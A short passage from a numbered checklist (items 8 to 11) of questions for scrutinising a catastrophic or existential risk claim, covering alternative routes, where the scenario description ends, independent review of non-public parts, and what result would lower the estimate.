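8. What other routes lead to the same outcome, and could the actor switch to one of them?
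9. Where does the description end, and does the label "catastrophic" or "existential" match that ending?
10. Who has checked the parts that are not public, and were they free to disagree in print?
11. What result would lower the estimate? If its defenders can't name one, no test will settle anything.
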